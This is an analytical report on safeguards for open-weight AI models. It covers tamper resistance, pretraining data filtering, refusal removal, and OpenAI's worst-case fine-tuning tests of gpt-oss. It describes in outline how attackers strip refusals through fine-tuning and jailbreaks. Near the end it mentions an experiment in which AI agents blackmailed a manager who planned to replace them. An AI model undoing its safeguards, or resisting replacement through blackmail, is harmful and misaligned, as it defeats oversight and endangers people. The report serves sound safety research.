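In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper and colleagues found that papers proposing a defence often report that it survived thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. When other researchers attacked such defences, the best held for only several hundred steps, where a step is one update of the weights after the model processes a small batch of examples. Defences that lasted longer usually removed much of the model's fluency and general knowledge. The UK AI Security Institute wrote in its 2025 post on open-weight risks that people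 could undo current methods with dozens of training examples in minutes.

The early estimates were too high because a safeguard is only as durable as the easiest attack that defeats it, and testers may miss that attack. A team that tries five attacks learns how much effort the easiest of those five takes, but a sixth may take less. Testing can therefore prove that a safeguard is weak, but it can show strength only against the attacks that someone tried. The people who design a defence are also likely to test it against the attacks they had in mind while designing it. A claim in a safety report that a model "resists 5,000 steps" means little unless the reader knows who attacked the model and how many approaches they tried.

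### Tampering as a way to measure ability

Tampering can also help estimate what a model can do. Suppose a model fails a virology test, then passes it after training on 50 related examples. Fifty examples can't teach much virology, so most of the knowledge must have been in the weights already. If the model needs hundreds of millions of tokens of virology before it passes, it probably learned the material from the new training. The amount of training needed therefore roughly indicates whether a safeguard was hiding the ability or the model lacked it.

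*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies, including one by Che and colleagues (2025), that found small amounts of fine-tuning especially efficient at bringing out hidden abilities. It also cites Che and colleagues for the argument that a model which withstands many different kinds of tampering probably lacks the dangerous ability altogether. Withstanding such tampering would be much stronger evidence than a refusal that the ability is absent, and just as useful to the developer of a closed model who wanted to show that clever prompts couldn't extract it.

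Tampering with a model gives a better estimate of its worst-case ability than prompting does, but the estimate is still a lower bound, since a more skilled attacker might get more out of the model. Most of the research has used fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues point out that nobody has tested tamper-resistant models against determined attackers who use other methods, such as merging them with other models or compressing them. Researchers also measure tamper resistance in different units, including steps, tokens, computing power and human effort, so two developers could publish figures that can't be compared. Few developers have published any. When Casper and colleagues wrote their review, OpenAI's gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported running adversarial fine-tuning tests before release.

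### Refusals hide more as models grow

Dombrowski and colleagues, most of them at the safety research organisation FAR.AI, built software that lets developers measure how much their refusals conceal. They estimated a model's "effective dangerous capability" by multiplying two numbers:

share of dangerous requests the model answers × share of questions it gets right on a test of hazardous knowledge.

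For the first number, they generated 283 requests about biological weapons, 312 about chemical weapons and 516 about cyberattacks. For the second, they used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which has nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on related but harmless topics. The safety gap is the difference between a model's result as released and its result with its refusals removed. They tested Meta's Llama-3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion weights, and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models, from half a billion to 72 billion.

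The released Llama models typically answered fewer than 5% of the dangerous biology requests, while versions with the refusals removed answered up to 95%. Accuracy on the knowledge test rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, and removing the refusals barely changed it.

Those figures explain why the gap widens with size. Assume, to keep the arithmetic simple, that both the smallest and the largest model answer 5% of dangerous requests as released and 95% when stripped. The gap is then 0.55 × 0.90, or about 0.50, for the small model and 0.85 × 0.90, or about 0.77, for the large one. (This understates the growth. Each question has four options, so guessing alone earns 25%. After correcting for guessing, the large model knows about 80% of the answers and the small one about 40%.)

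As released, most of the Llama models scored below 0.05, regardless of size. A developer that tested only with the refusals in place would conclude that a 405-billion-weight model was about as safe as one small enough to run on a phone. Llama 3.3 70B was the exception, complying with dangerous requests much more often than the other models even before anyone altered it.

The product is a crude measure. A model might pass a multiple-choice quiz and still give useless instructions, and Dombrowski and colleagues concede that their figure may be too high if models are worse at dangerous questions than at harmless ones. They tested only two model families, both now old, with ordinary refusal training and no special tamper resistance. One of their two methods for removing refusals lowered the quality of answers to harmless questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models.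 The other barely affected quality, so an attacker could use it to remove refusals and keep nearly all of the model's capability.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

The best evidence against the premise comes from models that never learned the dangerous material. Jain and colleagues observed in 2023 that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues, from the open research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford University, start from that observation and ask what would happen if the model had no dangerous abilities underneath.

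Researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The models differed mainly in whether the researchers had first removed text related to biological threats. They removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious ones, which cut 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of pretraining. For the last phase, they used a gentler version of the filter, in which a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents and some were kept. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

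The researchers measured the models' knowledge with the biology part of WMDP. Always choosing the longest answer got 46% of its questions right, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder version in which the model couldn't compare the options. The filtered models scored about at chance on this version, and their general knowledge showed no measurable decline.

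The team then trained the filtered models on biothreat-related papers for 10,000 steps (305 million tokens). The models' biothreat scores rose but remained well below the unfiltered model's. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much further training as the best protections the team had added after pretraining. Further training on ordinary text, the kind that accidentally weakens refusals, left their biothreat scores unchanged. The same training quickly undid the main rival method, circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful topics.

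The attack was cheap in absolute terms. It took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, which would cost roughly $100 at $3 per processor-hour. O'Brien and colleagues admit that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands. They thought data might be a bigger obstacle, since the team behind WMDP had spent over $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. Casper and colleagues are less sure that finding the data would hinder an attacker much.

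#### When a user supplies the missing information

A filtered model may still be able to help with a topic it knows little about if the user supplies the information. O'Brien and colleagues had another AI model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, and adding it to filtering made the models more robust overall, but no defence in the study withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied text.

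The paper points out that this behaviour can be useful in a hosted model. The provider could give trusted biologists access to a library of sensitive papers and withhold it from everyone else. The developer of an open-weight model cannot restrict access this way, because anyone can paste in a paper or connect the model to a search engine.

How much this matters depends on what the model adds for someone who already has the paper. In 2025 the team argued in a footnote that a person who could supply the text could also read it, so the model probably offered limited help. O'Brien (2026) took back that argument on the forum LessWrong in autumn 2026. He wrote that he had been thinking of chatbots and hadn't foreseen how useful AI agents would become. Although he knows how to program, he still gets "tremendous uplift" from agents that run his experiments around the clock. On this view, the labour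 a model provides is as much of a danger as the facts it contains, and filtering does little to limit that labour. O'Brien now thinks *Deep Ignorance* may have made filtering look more effective than it is, and worries that companies are treating it as a robust solution when it is insufficient by itself.

Filtering training data seems to work for precise technical knowledge that comes from a small part of the training text. It works less well for tendencies such as writing abusive text, and models trained without toxic material have sometimes been easier to trick. Hacking is particularly hard to filter because attackers need much of the same knowledge as good programmers and defenders. Casper and colleagues list it as an open question.

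### Tests on other models in 2026

The largest open-weight models now have trillions of weights, far more than the models in *Deep Ignorance*, so it matters whether filtering becomes more or less effective as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. They filtered individual tokens as well as whole documents, because models can learn from fragments of text. GPT-2, for example, picked up some French from stray phrases in English web pages. Their largest token-filtered model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering had a greater effect on larger models. *The Effectiveness and Durability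 of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found the same trend in models with 35 million to 3 billion weights, trained on data without viral proteins.

The factor of 7,000 describes the model's lack of knowledge at release, but an attacker cares about how much training it would take to teach the model afterwards. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) measured this for models of up to about 1 billion weights by counting how many tokens of medical papers a filtered model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered one. The smallest model needed about 130,000 tokens and the largest about 100,000, which is about the length of a novel. By this measure, filtering alone became no harder to undo as models grew.

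Glarou and Jaggi then added a second protection, a training step at regular intervals during pretraining that pushed the model away from predicting medical text correctly. Their largest model then needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone, and this advantage grew with each increase in model size. Suppression worked much better than removing the knowledge after pretraining, which increased the number of tokens needed by only about half at the largest size. However, 2.09 million tokens is only about one ten-thousandth of the model's pretraining text.

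Glarou and Jaggi's novel-length figure is hard to reconcile with O'Brien and colleagues' finding that 305 million tokens failed to bring their filtered models level with the unfiltered one. The gap is probably partly due to how each study measured recovery. Glarou and Jaggi tested only how well their models predicted medical prose, which a model can get better at by learning the vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their models could answer factual questions. The studies also differed in subject and model size. A safety report that gives the number of tokens needed to undo a safeguard therefore also has to say what counted as undoing it.

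None of these 2026 studies trained a model as large as the 2025 one, which had 6.9 billion weights. The closest thing to a large-scale test comes from industry. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training text and practice environments of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a Reuters report. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81%, against 90.5% for a version without these measures, and it still beat its predecessor. The 9.5-point drop is small compared with the near-chance results in biology. Maier describes K3.1 Pro as the same base model as Kimi K3 with different post-training. If that is right, much of the hacking knowledge was probably in the weights before the new filtering began, and the test provides little evidence about what filtering can do from the start. Neither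 score measures how quickly further training would bring the skill back. OpenAI's researchers found one version of filtering ineffective on gpt-oss, according to Casper and colleagues, though differences in how developers filter make such results hard to compare.

### Which safeguards a developer must choose early

The table lists the protections by the stage at which a developer has to add them. The results come from different tests, so they aren't directly comparable.

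| Protection | When the developer adds it | Result of further training | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | After pretraining | Answers to dangerous requests rose from under 5% to as much as 95% | Dombrowski and colleagues |
| Tamper-resistant training and removal of knowledge | After pretraining | The best lasted several hundred steps when other researchers attacked them | Casper and colleagues |
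| Filtering of documents, 6.9 billion weights | Before pretraining | Still well short of the unfiltered model on a biology test after 10,000 steps | O'Brien and colleagues |
| Filtering of documents, about 1 billion weights | Before pretraining | Matched the unfiltered model on medical text after 0.10 million tokens | Glarou and Jaggi |
| Filtering plus suppression, about 1 billion weights | Before and during pretraining | Matched the unfiltered model on medical text after 2.09 million tokens | Glarou and Jaggi |

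A developer has to choose the stronger protections before it knows what the finished model can do. Casper and colleagues note that a bad filter may reveal itself only at the end of a long training run, and fixing it could mean starting again. So a company that first thinks about open release a few weeks before launch, and then finds a dangerous ability, has mostly weak remedies left. It can keep the weights private, pay for another training run, or add a protection that other people are likely to undo. Pretraining is thus an earlier point of no return, though in this case only money and time stand in the way of going back. (Refusals needn't suffer from the early choice. Rathi and Radford found that token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered ones did.)

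The safety report would need to state which subjects the developer filtered from the training data, how much text it removed, how it checked the filter, and how much useful knowledge the model lost as a result. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that several frontier developers mentioned filtering, but none gave precise details of this kind. Without these details, an outside expert can't tell a thorough filter from a superficial one. Asking the model won't easily settle the question, since a model that refuses to answer and one that lacks the knowledge may give similar responses.

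Refusal scores are still useful in such a report, because most people will run the model largely unmodified, and businesses building products on it want to know how it behaves. But the scores reveal very little about misuse after release. Worst-case tests are more informative, especially if the developer runs them after several different amounts of further training, with and without relevant documents for the model to read, and reports the money and data each attack required. The UK AI Security Institute's safeguards team identified two measures as the most important for open-weight models: curating the training data, and audits in which outsiders get full access to the weights so they can try altering the model before anyone else can.

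## OpenAI's gpt-oss model card and its worst-case tests

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b with a model card, which warned that attackers could retrain the models for harm "without the possibility for OpenAI to implement additional mitigations or to revoke access". To simulate such an attack before the release, OpenAI trained copies of the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and measured the results. This is the clearest case of a developer building its safety documentation around the permanence of a release, though the tests left out some important things.

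OpenAI called the document a model card, not a system card, because other people would build the systems around gpt-oss. The refusal rates it reports therefore apply only to the weights as released, not to products built on them.

OpenAI warned developers building on the gpt-oss models about some weaknesses. The models resist known jailbreak prompts about as well as o4-mini, a smaller closed OpenAI model, but they are worse at following a deployer's instructions when a user tries to override them. In one test, the deployer forbids the model to say "access granted" and the user tries to make it say so. The larger gpt-oss model passed 78% of the time and the smaller one 64%, against 92% for o4-mini. OpenAI concluded that a business using gpt-oss may be less able to block a jailbreak with a stricter instruction than OpenAI is with its own closed model. It also warned developers to filter the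 models' written-out reasoning before showing it to users.

### Two questions that a hosted model doesn't raise

OpenAI's safety framework tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). OpenAI first tested gpt-oss-120b as released and found it below the "High" threshold in all three. It then examined whether attackers could fine-tune the model to reach High in the biological and chemical or cyber categories, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models can already do in biology. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviewed the evidence and concluded that even strong fine-tuning did not bring the model to High. OpenAI also found that on most biology tests, at least one existing open model scored at or near gpt-oss-120b's level.

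The first limit is absolute and the second depends on marginal risk, so a model can pass one and fail the other. For example, a model well below High could still be far better at biology than anything else people can download, while one above High might only match a rival's. OpenAI did not explain what it would have done with a mixed result. In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) thought the two limits were the right rule "if getting different answers would have meant not releasing". The card does not show whether different answers would have stopped the release.

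New open models came out while OpenAI was comparing gpt-oss with existing ones. At first the company mainly used DeepSeek's R1-0528, and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, found that a fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b generally did better. Then Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot released Kimi K2. OpenAI's own follow-up tests found both competitive with the fine-tuned model, which therefore looked like a smaller advance than it would have if OpenAI had finished slightly earlier.

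### The attacker OpenAI assumed

OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues describe the method in a companion paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker can't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, but can do a lot of further training on it.

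Wallace and colleagues first removed the model's refusals using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. They rewarded answers that complied with unsafe requests, and refusals of such requests fell to nearly 0% while the model kept its score on a general science test. They then trained the model further in each dangerous field, giving it practice with a web browser and specialist material for biology, and security puzzles for hacking. They published only an outline of these methods and kept the altered weights private.

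The tests assume an attacker with OpenAI's training methods, which few groups have, and Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of the biology data took more expertise than a novice would have. But a real attacker could have more money, or better methods later on. METR, which reviewed the tests, noted that OpenAI had not asked it to consider actors with more resources. It gave the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights, which others could train further.

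The assumptions also don't account for techniques improving over time. OpenAI tested what its best techniques could do in the summer of 2025, but people will still have the weights when better ones exist.

### Results in biology

OpenAI's main comparison used four tests. One is a multiple-choice quiz on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people outside a field rarely have. Another requires long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. ProtocolQA requires the model to correct an error in a published laboratory procedure. TroubleshootingBench does the same with procedures that scientists wrote from their own lab work and that are not online.

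The table gives the paper's percentage scores as reported by Papernotes, a site that summarises machine-learning papers. OpenAI tested the other companies' open models without a browser or extra training. It tested its own o3, a stronger closed model it had judged to be below High, with a browser and no refusals.

| Model | Tacit knowledge | Written threat questions | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
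|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, original | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, refusals removed | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b, refusals removed, with browser and biology training | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 68.7 | 74.4 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 74.6 | 66.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen 3 Thinking | 67.8 | 76.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
| o3 | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |

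(The table puts o3 about a point ahead of the fine-tuned gpt-oss on tacit knowledge. In the text of their paper, Wallace and colleagues put gpt-oss a point ahead. Either way it's a tie.)

The results in the second column are the best argument for worst-case testing. The original model scored zero on the written threat questions because it refused them all. After OpenAI removed the refusals, the score rose to 62.5, and all later training added only nine points.

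The extra training achieved much less in the other columns. It added about eight points on tacit knowledge, nearly all of them from the browser, and two or three on the laboratory tests. ProtocolQA mattered most to the verdict. METR explains that o3 had beaten the expert baseline on all of OpenAI's four earlier biology tests except ProtocolQA. After extra practice aimed at the skill ProtocolQA tests, gpt-oss scored 28.2 against an expert baseline of 54. It also fell short of the expert score of 36.4 on TroubleshootingBench. On the written threat questions, though, the fine-tuned model scored far above the experts, who got only about 20.

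OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss stays below High therefore rests largely on two tests of troubleshooting laboratory procedures. Troubleshooting is a sensible skill to test, because a novice who can find all the facts may still be unable to make an experiment work. But the tests are written, and a commenter with laboratory experience, replying to a forum post about the results, pointed out that much of the skill is in things like holding a pipette without contaminating the sample, which no written test measures. So a high score might overstate how much the model helps a novice, and a low score can't rule out other kinds of help.

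#### Compared with other open models

The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the most capable open model in these tests, though usually by a small margin. The exception was TroubleshootingBench, a test whose answers the models couldn't have found online. Both the original and the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat all three rivals there by a statistically significant margin. Wallace and colleagues scored the models on 52 questions, so the fine-tuned model's lead over DeepSeek was about four questions. OpenAI accurately wrote that another open model came close on most tests, but the TroubleshootingBench result deserves more attention than it got.

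The comparison was also uneven, since only gpt-oss received the extra training. Wallace and colleagues say they didn't have the capacity to train every rival model the same way, and expect the differences to have favoured gpt-oss. This errs on the side of caution, because it overstates the marginal risk of the release. But the other companies' models could probably have done better after the same training, so nobody had measured how dangerous the existing open models already were in the worst case.

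SecureBio ran four further tests. On average, the fine-tuned versions did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. On SecureBio's virology questions, however, the extra training seems to have lowered scores. gpt-oss scored 42.2 with only the refusals removed, 38.2 with a browser as well, and 36.4 with biology training added to both, compared with 40.7 for DeepSeek without a browser. Some of this difference is probably noise. But an attacker can choose whichever version works best for the task, so a worst-case report should give the highest score any version achieved on each test, rather than the results of one supposedly worst-case model.

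OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's pretraining data. It did not do this for o4-mini, yet the two models had about the same biology scores once OpenAI had removed their refusals. Wallace and colleagues took this to mean that filtering hadn't easily lowered gpt-oss's biology ability. They also inferred that an attacker might not gain much by putting the missing text back, but they didn't test this.

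In the first version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues wrote that the results had contributed to the decision to release the model. The abstract of the version for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, instead ends by saying they believe the "net new harm" from release is limited, which is a somewhat larger claim. The scores are decent evidence about what the model can do, but harm also depends on who uses it and how cheaply they can run it. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they treated test scores as the only factor in marginal risk.

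### Results in hacking

OpenAI tested hacking ability with capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately weak program to find hidden text. It trained gpt-oss on 264 of them and kept the professional-level ones for the final test. The training raised the score by less than the margin of error and left it three points below o3's. OpenAI also tested the models on five simulated networks, where an attacker has to chain several steps together. No model solved any of them unaided.

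The gain was small partly because the original model never refused these tasks, so removing refusals couldn't help. A browser barely helped because the model didn't try to use it in 74% of attempts and found something useful in only 4%. Most failures came from a general weakness at long tasks. For example, the model gave up on a promising approach or waited too long for a command to finish. Other techniques, including having the model choose the best of several possible next moves, never added more than four points.

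Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss could solve 75% of the professional challenges if it had 367 attempts at each. They thought needing so many attempts would deter an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live system, but that a well-resourced group could manage them when searching open-source code for flaws. The search of open-source code is the greater concern because no provider can limit the number of attempts once the weights are public.

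OpenAI's later results show how quickly conclusions about a model's hacking ability can become outdated. OpenAI reported in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that its closed models' scores on capture-the-flag challenges rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. These were different models, so the increase doesn't prove that better training would have revealed hidden skill in gpt-oss. But OpenAI's worst-case test in August did not include whatever the company learned about training models to hack over the next three months. Other people will learn it too, and some of them will have the gpt-oss weights to apply it to.

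### What the outside reviewers could change

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its worst-case testing method. The reviewers saw a draft of the paper, details of the training data and early results from applying the method to o4-mini, and they could question the researchers at a meeting. After receiving their recommendations, OpenAI ran the gpt-oss experiments while it could still withhold the weights.

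METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI had told the reviewers to suggest only things that were relevant to catastrophic risk and that it could do within 14 business days. The recommendations covered additional tests and better ways of drawing out dangerous abilities. METR didn't assess the model as a whole or judge whether OpenAI should release the weights, so its involvement wasn't approval of the release.

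The review improved the tests. OpenAI fixed a version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated performance, added training data closer to that test, and separated refusals from failures caused by lack of ability. It also added a troubleshooting test with questions that weren't online. This was evidently TroubleshootingBench, so the reviewers had prompted the test that gave the clearest sign that gpt-oss was ahead of other open models.

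The counts of accepted recommendations differ slightly. In the model card, OpenAI wrote that it had acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations from all reviewers, including 9 of the 12 they marked as urgent. METR took the card to mean that OpenAI had adopted nine of METR's own 17, but the entries in METR's table add up to eight. The difference is probably due to one urgent item, METR's request for clear criteria for classing a model as High. OpenAI listed this as done because it had "clarified the preparedness criteria", while METR counted it as only partly addressed.

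OpenAI had not published the scores that would make a model High or its reasons for choosing them. It described the decision as a holistic one based on test results, possible threats and safeguards. When METR asked again after the paper came out, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but didn't share them or explain how it had registered them. Readers can see that gpt-oss scored 28.2 on ProtocolQA but can't check whether that was below a threshold OpenAI set beforehand. Judging the evidence as a whole may be reasonable, since no single test captures the risk, but a company that does so in private can change its threshold without anyone noticing.

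METR published its account in October 2025, more than two months after the release. Its non-disclosure agreement required it to submit the text to OpenAI for approval. METR says it didn't change its conclusions, but it removed one passage about how the published paper differed from an earlier draft, because OpenAI regards drafts as confidential. OpenAI therefore had the independent evidence in time to adjust its tests, but the public saw it too late to act on it.

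### What OpenAI left out of the early testing

OpenAI did no worst-case training for self-improvement. Wallace and colleagues argue that the model was nowhere near High in this category, which would require it to help every OpenAI researcher as much as a capable mid-career research engineer would. They add that gpt-oss had already been trained heavily on software and research tasks, so a little more training was unlikely to bring out much more capability. OpenAI did test the released models on replicating research papers and reproducing its own engineers' code changes, and the models scored no better than o3 and o4-mini. Skipping the worst-case training seems reasonable, also because the risk from self-improvement depends more on a laboratory with a lot of computing power than on one person with a laptop.

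OpenAI tested the smaller model less, with weaker justification. It ran its framework's biology and hacking tests only on the larger model, gpt-oss-120b. If the larger model can't reach High, the smaller one almost certainly can't either. But the smaller one needs far less memory, so more people can use it in private, and it did worse on several of the ordinary safety tests. On a harder set of conversations modelled on real use, it gave safe responses to 74% of prompts about violent wrongdoing, against 82% for the larger model. Users could also much more easily persuade it to output a phrase that the developer had told it not to. These weaknesses are far from catastrophic risks, but they affect people who build products on the smaller model, and OpenAI can't fix their copies.

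The chemical half of the biological and chemical category also got little direct testing. All five tests in the card's overview of this category concern biology. OpenAI explains in its documentation for another model that it prioritizes biology because the potential harm is more severe, and that it uses the biology results to represent the whole category. That may be a fair allocation of effort, but "did not reach High capability in Biological and Chemical Risk" is a broader claim than the tests support.

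OpenAI published the model card on the day it released the weights. Three groups of experts could object beforehand, but only to the method, and the public could not read about the risks until the weights were out.

### The GPT-5 system card, two days later

OpenAI released GPT-5, a closed model, on 7 August, the same week as its open model gpt-oss. Comparing the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) with the gpt-oss model card shows what the company did for each.

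| | gpt-oss | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Public weights | OpenAI's apps and API |
| Rating in biology | Below High, even after worst-case training | Treated as High, as a precaution |
| Versions tested for dangerous abilities | Original; refusals removed; trained further in biology and hacking | Original; refusals removed |
| Outside help | Three reviewers of the method, one of which also tested the model | More than 400 testers, who worked over 5,000 hours, and specialist firms |
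| Later additions | A short report on two models derived from gpt-oss | A new section in April 2026 on monitoring the model's reasoning |

OpenAI documented GPT-5 more fully than gpt-oss by most measures. Besides the outside testers, Microsoft's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, spent several weeks on GPT-5 and generated almost a million hostile conversations. OpenAI also reported at length on deception, flattery and invented facts. The gpt-oss tests went further only in training the model to be more dangerous. OpenAI therefore responded to irreversibility with a different kind of analysis rather than more of it. Part of the difference makes sense, because many of GPT-5's testers were attacking filters and products that gpt-oss doesn't have.

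OpenAI's biology classifications are harder to reconcile. It treated GPT-5 as High and gpt-oss as below High, but the two models scored about the same when SecureBio gave them the same four written tests. With refusals removed, gpt-oss without a browser and GPT-5's reasoning model both averaged about 45%. These are simple averages of the published scores, and the set-ups may have differed.

The models' different results on laboratory tests, which OpenAI weighs heavily, explain part of this. On TroubleshootingBench, GPT-5's reasoning model scored a point above o3, while the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored more than six points below o3. OpenAI also had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could help a novice create a biological threat. It said it was treating the model as High mainly to prepare the organisation for future updates, which might make the model more capable.

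But gpt-oss will get updates too, and OpenAI won't control them. If the prospect of later improvement justified caution with GPT-5, it would seem to justify at least as much with a model that anybody can improve. OpenAI's best answer is that it had already tried such improvements in its worst-case training. That training covers an attacker with 2025 methods and a seven-figure budget, but not later advances.

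OpenAI rated GPT-5 High as a precaution, which required extra safeguards but still let it launch the product. The same rating for gpt-oss would probably have meant cancelling the release, because most of those safeguards don't apply once the weights are released. A developer of an open-weight model therefore has a stronger incentive to find that a borderline model falls just below the High threshold. This makes the unpublished thresholds a bigger problem for gpt-oss than for GPT-5, though it doesn't mean OpenAI skewed the result.

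### Critics and defenders

Many past critics of OpenAI thought it had done the testing well. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher quoted by Mowshowitz, credited the company with doing some fine-tuning, getting useful outside feedback, and listing which recommendations it had declined. He added that OpenAI had once committed to tests this rigorous for all its frontier models, had not kept the commitment, and had then quietly removed it. David Manheim, who opposes open release of frontier models, wrote that OpenAI seemed to have handled this release "as responsibly as possible; a very low bar". He thought the model was unlikely to be much more useful to a bioterrorist than what was already available without monitoring.

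In *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model (GPT-oss-120b)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025), a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated that there was perhaps a 25% chance that people would in retrospect judge gpt-oss-120b to have met OpenAI's High threshold. His figure for o3 was 35%. He thought OpenAI had fairly strong evidence that gpt-oss was not much better than other open models, but he didn't think this ruled out High capability. He guessed that the release would cause around 2,000 additional bioterrorism deaths in expectation, which is an average over possible outcomes, most of which would involve no deaths. He still tentatively supported the release because he expected it to save more lives in the long run, partly by helping safety research.

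These numbers are one informed person's guesses, but they show that two people can agree on every test score and still disagree about the release, because they value open research differently or because one looks at the absolute level of risk and the other at the change in it. Greenblatt thought the absolute level more relevant for avoiding a race to the bottom. Wallace and colleagues make a similar concession when they warn that small steps from one open release to the next could add up to High.

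Mowshowitz thought this was already happening. OpenAI had made a smaller and cheaper model that was somewhat better than its rivals, and had released it because it wasn't *much* better, and the next company could do the same. He also noted that cost is missing from the comparison. Kimi K2 has about a trillion weights, more than eight times as many as gpt-oss-120b, so a person who couldn't run Kimi K2 might well be able to run gpt-oss. (He wasn't sure this mattered to malicious users.)

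Mowshowitz mainly objected to a danger that OpenAI hadn't discussed in the card. Other companies could train their own models on gpt-oss's answers and unfiltered reasoning, and work out some of OpenAI's methods. He expected this to help Chinese developers most, and for that reason he called the release a huge mistake, even leaving aside direct misuse. A worst-case test of gpt-oss can't measure this harm, because it would come through someone else's later model. Whether it counts as a harm depends on how one feels about stronger Chinese models, and Mowshowitz said he would love to be wrong about the prediction.

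The opposite criticism was that gpt-oss was too weak to worry about. One commenter on Greenblatt's post said that independent tests on private benchmarks had put the larger model below o4-mini and sometimes below much smaller Qwen models, and judged its risk to be close to zero. OpenAI's own results give this some support. Without a browser, the larger model answered 78% of the questions wrong in a test of short factual queries, and the smaller one 91%. If the commenter is right, OpenAI's benchmarks overstated the model's usefulness to everyone, including attackers, and the worst-case tests overestimated the risk.

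### What later testing and use showed

Within days of the release, Mowshowitz collected complaints that the model was too cautious, including one from a person who couldn't get it to admit that he was typing the lyrics of a well-known rap song. He also passed on a user's claim to have found a trick that made the model comply with forbidden requests nearly every time. OpenAI's own test had found the larger model safe in about 98% of cases against known jailbreaks. Both can be true, since the test used attacks that already existed, and its score is a poor guide to how the model will handle new ones.

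Other early tests were more favorable to gpt-oss. The LessWrong post *GPT-oss is an extremely stupid model* describes a user's attempt to repeat an Anthropic experiment in which an AI agent learns that a manager plans to replace it and is having an affair. In Anthropic's version, Claude 4 blackmailed the manager. The user got similar behaviour from Grok 4, Kimi K2 and a Qwen model, but not from gpt-oss. This is one informal test of one scenario, and a model can also fail to blackmail because it doesn't understand the situation.

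OpenAI also invited outside testing through a contest on Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions. *Kaggle OpenAI Red-Teaming Challenge*, an account by the participant ndurner, reports that results varied greatly between the companies hosting the model and between runs on the same host. Some seemingly important findings disappeared under proper statistical analysis. Open weights let many people look for flaws, but when people run the model in different ways, they can't easily tell a flaw in the weights from a problem with a particular server. Mowshowitz likewise suspected that faulty set-ups had affected some of the poor reviews. The scores in a model card also hold only for a particular way of running the model, and the developer of an open-weight model can't make anyone else run it that way.

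In October 2025 OpenAI released two more open-weight models, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, made by training the originals to sort content according to a user's written policy. A website might use one to label posts that break its rules. OpenAI said in its *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) that it had trained them without additional biology or cybersecurity data, and that its earlier worst-case findings therefore applied to them too.

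Skipping a second round of expensive training was a sound way to save effort. Anyone who wanted to build something dangerous could already start from the original gpt-oss, so the new models offered an attacker little more, and OpenAI would have learned almost nothing from the extra training. The shortcut would be much less safe for a derived model that had learned new skills. It also relies on the developer's account of the training data, which outsiders can't check.

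OpenAI ran ordinary safety tests on the gpt-oss-safeguard models in chat settings. It advises against using them for chat, but reasoned that someone could because the models are open. Cisco later attacked the models in conversation and concluded in *How Safe Are gpt-oss-safeguard Models* that no single version gave adequate protection by itself. Cisco acknowledged that the models were not intended for chat, but added that OpenAI cannot prevent that use.

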